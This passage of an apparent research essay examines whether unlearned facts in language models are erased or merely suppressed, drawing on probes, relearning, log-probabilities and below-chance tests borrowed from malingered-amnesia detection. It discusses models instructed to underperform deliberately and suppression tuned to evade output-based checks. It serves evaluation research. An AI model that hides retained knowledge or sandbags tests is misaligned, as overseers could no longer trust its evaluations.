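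Dingeto takes this as evidence that the knowledge is gone, but allows that light retraining might bring some of it back. Kaleem's relearning result gives reason to doubt that the knowledge is gone. RMU's meaningless vector could also make the reading unreliable, whether or not the weights still held the facts.

There are at least three ways to explain a model that fails the probe and relearns quickly.

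The block may act before the model retrieves the fact. In the two-vector example, a coefficient of zero keeps (3, 0) out of the hidden state, so a probe can't find it there, although the vector is still in the weights. Kaleem's suppressed models all hide the answer after the lower layers have retrieved it, so tests on them show that probes can detect a late block, but not whether probes can detect an early one.

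Another possibility is that the hidden states still contain the city in a form these probes can't detect. The probes were linear and used only the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. In Samanta and colleagues' autoencoder, a probe built from decision trees still found a feature that a linear probe could barely detect.

Alternatively, the fact may be partly damaged. Kaleem suggests that fast relearning may depend on weights that are still close to their values after the model first learned the fact. That could be true whether the stored fact is damaged or blocked, since lesioned networks can also relearn quickly.

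Two more models with known states would help decide between the three explanations. The first is the taught model, frozen, with a small removable add-on trained in its early layers to suppress the cities. The facts are still in this model, because removing the add-on restores them. If probes score it as low as the never-taught model, then a low probe score does not show that the facts are absent. The second is a copy of the taught model damaged with random noise until its probe score is as low as NPO's. Deeb and Roger's experiment lacked this kind of control. More flexible probes, applied at every position in the prompt and to the never-taught model as well, would test the remaining explanation. I can only guess that the answer is a mixture, since the three explanations are compatible and different facts in one model could be in different states.

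Slow relearning isn't reliable evidence that knowledge is gone, either. *UNO* (2025) retrained image generators on a few examples of what they had unlearned. With handwritten digits, every unlearned model learned less from these examples than a model that had never been taught the material. With faces, every unlearned model learned more.

All of Kaleem's results come from small models and 48 facts with one-word answers, which the models had learned shortly before unlearning them. Knowledge from a model's original training, or answers several words long, might behave differently.

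### Answers less likely than a guess

The log-probability of the correct city flagged every unlearned model, including those that passed the probes. In GPT-2, it averaged −9.0 for the never-taught model, −46 and −28 for the suppressed models, and −33 and −36 for the two NPO models. Each drop of 1 divides the probability by about 2.7, so even at −28 the correct city is around 180 million times less likely than in the never-taught model. The AUROC was between 0.10 and 0.17 for every unlearned model, far below the chance level of 0.5.

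NPO's loss explains much of this. The loss pushes an answer's probability down with a weight that shrinks as the answer becomes less likely, but the weight shrinks slowly with Kaleem's setting of β = 0.1. When the answer is a hundredth as likely as before unlearning, the weight is still 0.77, compared with 0.02 for β = 1. With β = 0.1, it doesn't reach 0.02 until the log-probability has fallen by 46. Nothing in the forget loss makes the probability stop falling at the level expected of a model that was never taught the answer.

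Some of the fall is unrelated to the forget set. Kaleem measured this part on the 48 people no model was taught about, since no model should be suppressing their cities.

| Model | Fall for people never taught | Further fall for the forget set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, suppressed, last layer trained | 14.1 | 22.7 | 36.8 |
| GPT-2, suppressed, last three layers trained | 10.0 | 8.6 | 18.6 |
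| GPT-2, NPO, first run | 15.9 | 7.8 | 23.7 |
| GPT-2, NPO, second run | 16.8 | 9.7 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3, NPO, three runs | 10.0–14.6 | 13.2–31.5 | 23.2–46.1 |
| Qwen3, RMU | 1.2 | 6.7 | 7.8 |

About two-thirds of the fall in the GPT-2 NPO models is of this general kind, but the part specific to the forget set is still large. Even in RMU, where that part is 6.7 nats, it makes the correct city about 800 times less likely.

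Kaleem calls the general part damage, but it is limited to this kind of question. It can't be damage to language as a whole, because the perplexity limit kept the average loss on ordinary sentences from rising by more than 0.18 in the GPT-2 models. A block that responded to "was born in the city of" followed by nothing familiar would have the same effect on questions about people the model never knew, while the retain loss protected questions about the people it did know. If unlearning produced such a block, some of what Kaleem subtracts is due to the block, and the middle column is an underestimate.

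Other papers report compatible results. *FaLW* (2026) reports that a model unlearned with SalUn, a different method, consistently gives forgotten data lower probability than a retrained model does. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) shows that simple classifiers can often detect unlearning from a model's outputs.

In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught invented facts to nine models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, five times each, and trained a reference model that was never taught them for each of the 45 cases. Gradient ascent and NPO raised the loss on the forgotten facts far above the reference. *Compared to What?* cites a gap of about 2.8 from their work as the same effect, but that gap runs in the opposite direction. It is a difference in loss, so −2.82 means that the forgotten answers were about 17 times *more* likely than they should have been. These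 models had looked close to the reference on the wordings used in training, but new wordings revealed leftover knowledge. A tester should therefore check several wordings and look for probabilities that are too high as well as too low.

Yang and Yeung also built models with known internal states. For one of them, they took the taught model and subtracted 10 from the final score of each forgotten answer. Nothing inside the model changed, so this is pure suppression. In 12 of the 45 cases, the penalty happened to leave the answers at about the never-taught level, and the model passed every test based on outputs. Over-suppression is therefore a sign of careless suppression, and a developer could avoid it by tuning the penalty.

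The second was a pure gate. It sent any prompt that named a forgotten subject to the original, untaught model and every other prompt to the taught model. Their screen for leftover knowledge caught it in 35 of 45 cases, but for a rather accidental reason. The screen compares how far a model's loss has shifted from the original model's on forgotten facts and on facts it never learned. It caught the gated model because the first shift is exactly zero and the second isn't, since teaching had slightly changed the taught model's guesses about everything.

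### Scoring below chance

Clinicians use similar reasoning when they suspect that someone is faking memory loss. They ask a series of questions, each with two equally plausible answers. A person who remembers nothing should get about half right. A person who gets far fewer right must know the right answers and be avoiding them.

Zago, Piacquadio and colleagues (2019), in *The Detection of Malingered Amnesia*, retell the case of LG, a 64-year-old man charged with murdering his wife, who said he remembered nothing of it. Examiners gave him a list of 20 words and then asked him to pick each word out of a pair. He got three right. The number of ways to get exactly k right out of 20 is the binomial coefficient C(20, k), and a guesser is equally likely to produce any of the 2²⁰ patterns of right and wrong answers, so

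P(3 or fewer right) = (1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140) / 1,048,576 = 0.0013

A guesser would do this badly about once in 780 attempts.

Such a figure is only the chance of scoring that low by guessing. *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* (Jelicic, 2018) describes a man who had stabbed his girlfriend and got 6 of 20 questions about the crime right. The same sum gives 5.8%, and Jelicic concludes that there was a less than 6% chance that the amnesia was genuine. There was other evidence against this man, but the chance that a low scorer is genuine also depends on how many claimants feign and how often they score this low. If one claimant in ten feigned and half of those scored this low, about half of the low scorers would be genuine. Clinicians also disagree about the threshold for calling a score below chance. *Determination of the smoking gun of intent* (Binder and Chafetz, 2017) argues for 0.20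 instead of 0.05, which would count 7 right out of 20 as below chance. The 0.05 threshold requires 5 or fewer.

The test detects only 40% to 60% of people who feign, though it clears about 95% of genuine cases, according to Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*. Nearly half of those who feign mix right and wrong answers on purpose, so their scores land near chance. Yang and Yeung's well-placed penalty also goes undetected because it happens to produce scores near chance.

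This resembles over-suppression because in both cases the output depends on which answer is correct. But the resemblance is limited, so the same inference may not apply.

First, the clinical version of the test would have missed Kaleem's models. The suppressed GPT-2 models still got 14.6% of the forget set right, above the 8% expected from guessing among 12 cities. The log-probability compares the correct city with every token in the vocabulary, while accuracy compares the cities only with each other. Training seems to have lowered the probability of all the cities together.

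A model can score below chance without any intent to deceive, and deliberate underperformance doesn't always produce such a score. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* (Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum, 2020) points out that even when people take hearing tests, a below-chance score can come from faulty equipment or a systematic mistake. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) looked for below-chance scores in three small chat models, using questions with ten options. When told to underperform deliberately, none of the models fell below chance in any of four subjects. Llama 3 8B mostly answered E or F, regardless of which option was correct. When told to pick the least likely option, Qwen2.5 7B got as few as 2.4% right because it followed the instruction.

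The most serious limit is that over-suppression may reflect knowledge supplied by the unlearning itself. Nobody taught LG which words to avoid, so he must have remembered the list. NPO does teach a model what to avoid, because its forget loss contains the correct answers. It could erase a person's city completely and then go on lowering the probability of "Paris" for that name. The original store would be gone, but the model would still hold information about the right answer, so by Deeb and Roger's strict definition the fact would not be gone. A simple check would be to run NPO on one of Kaleem's never-taught models, with the true cities as the answers to suppress. If their log-probabilities fall as far as they did in the suppressed models, over-suppression shows that a model has gone through unlearning, but not whether it kept what it had learned before.
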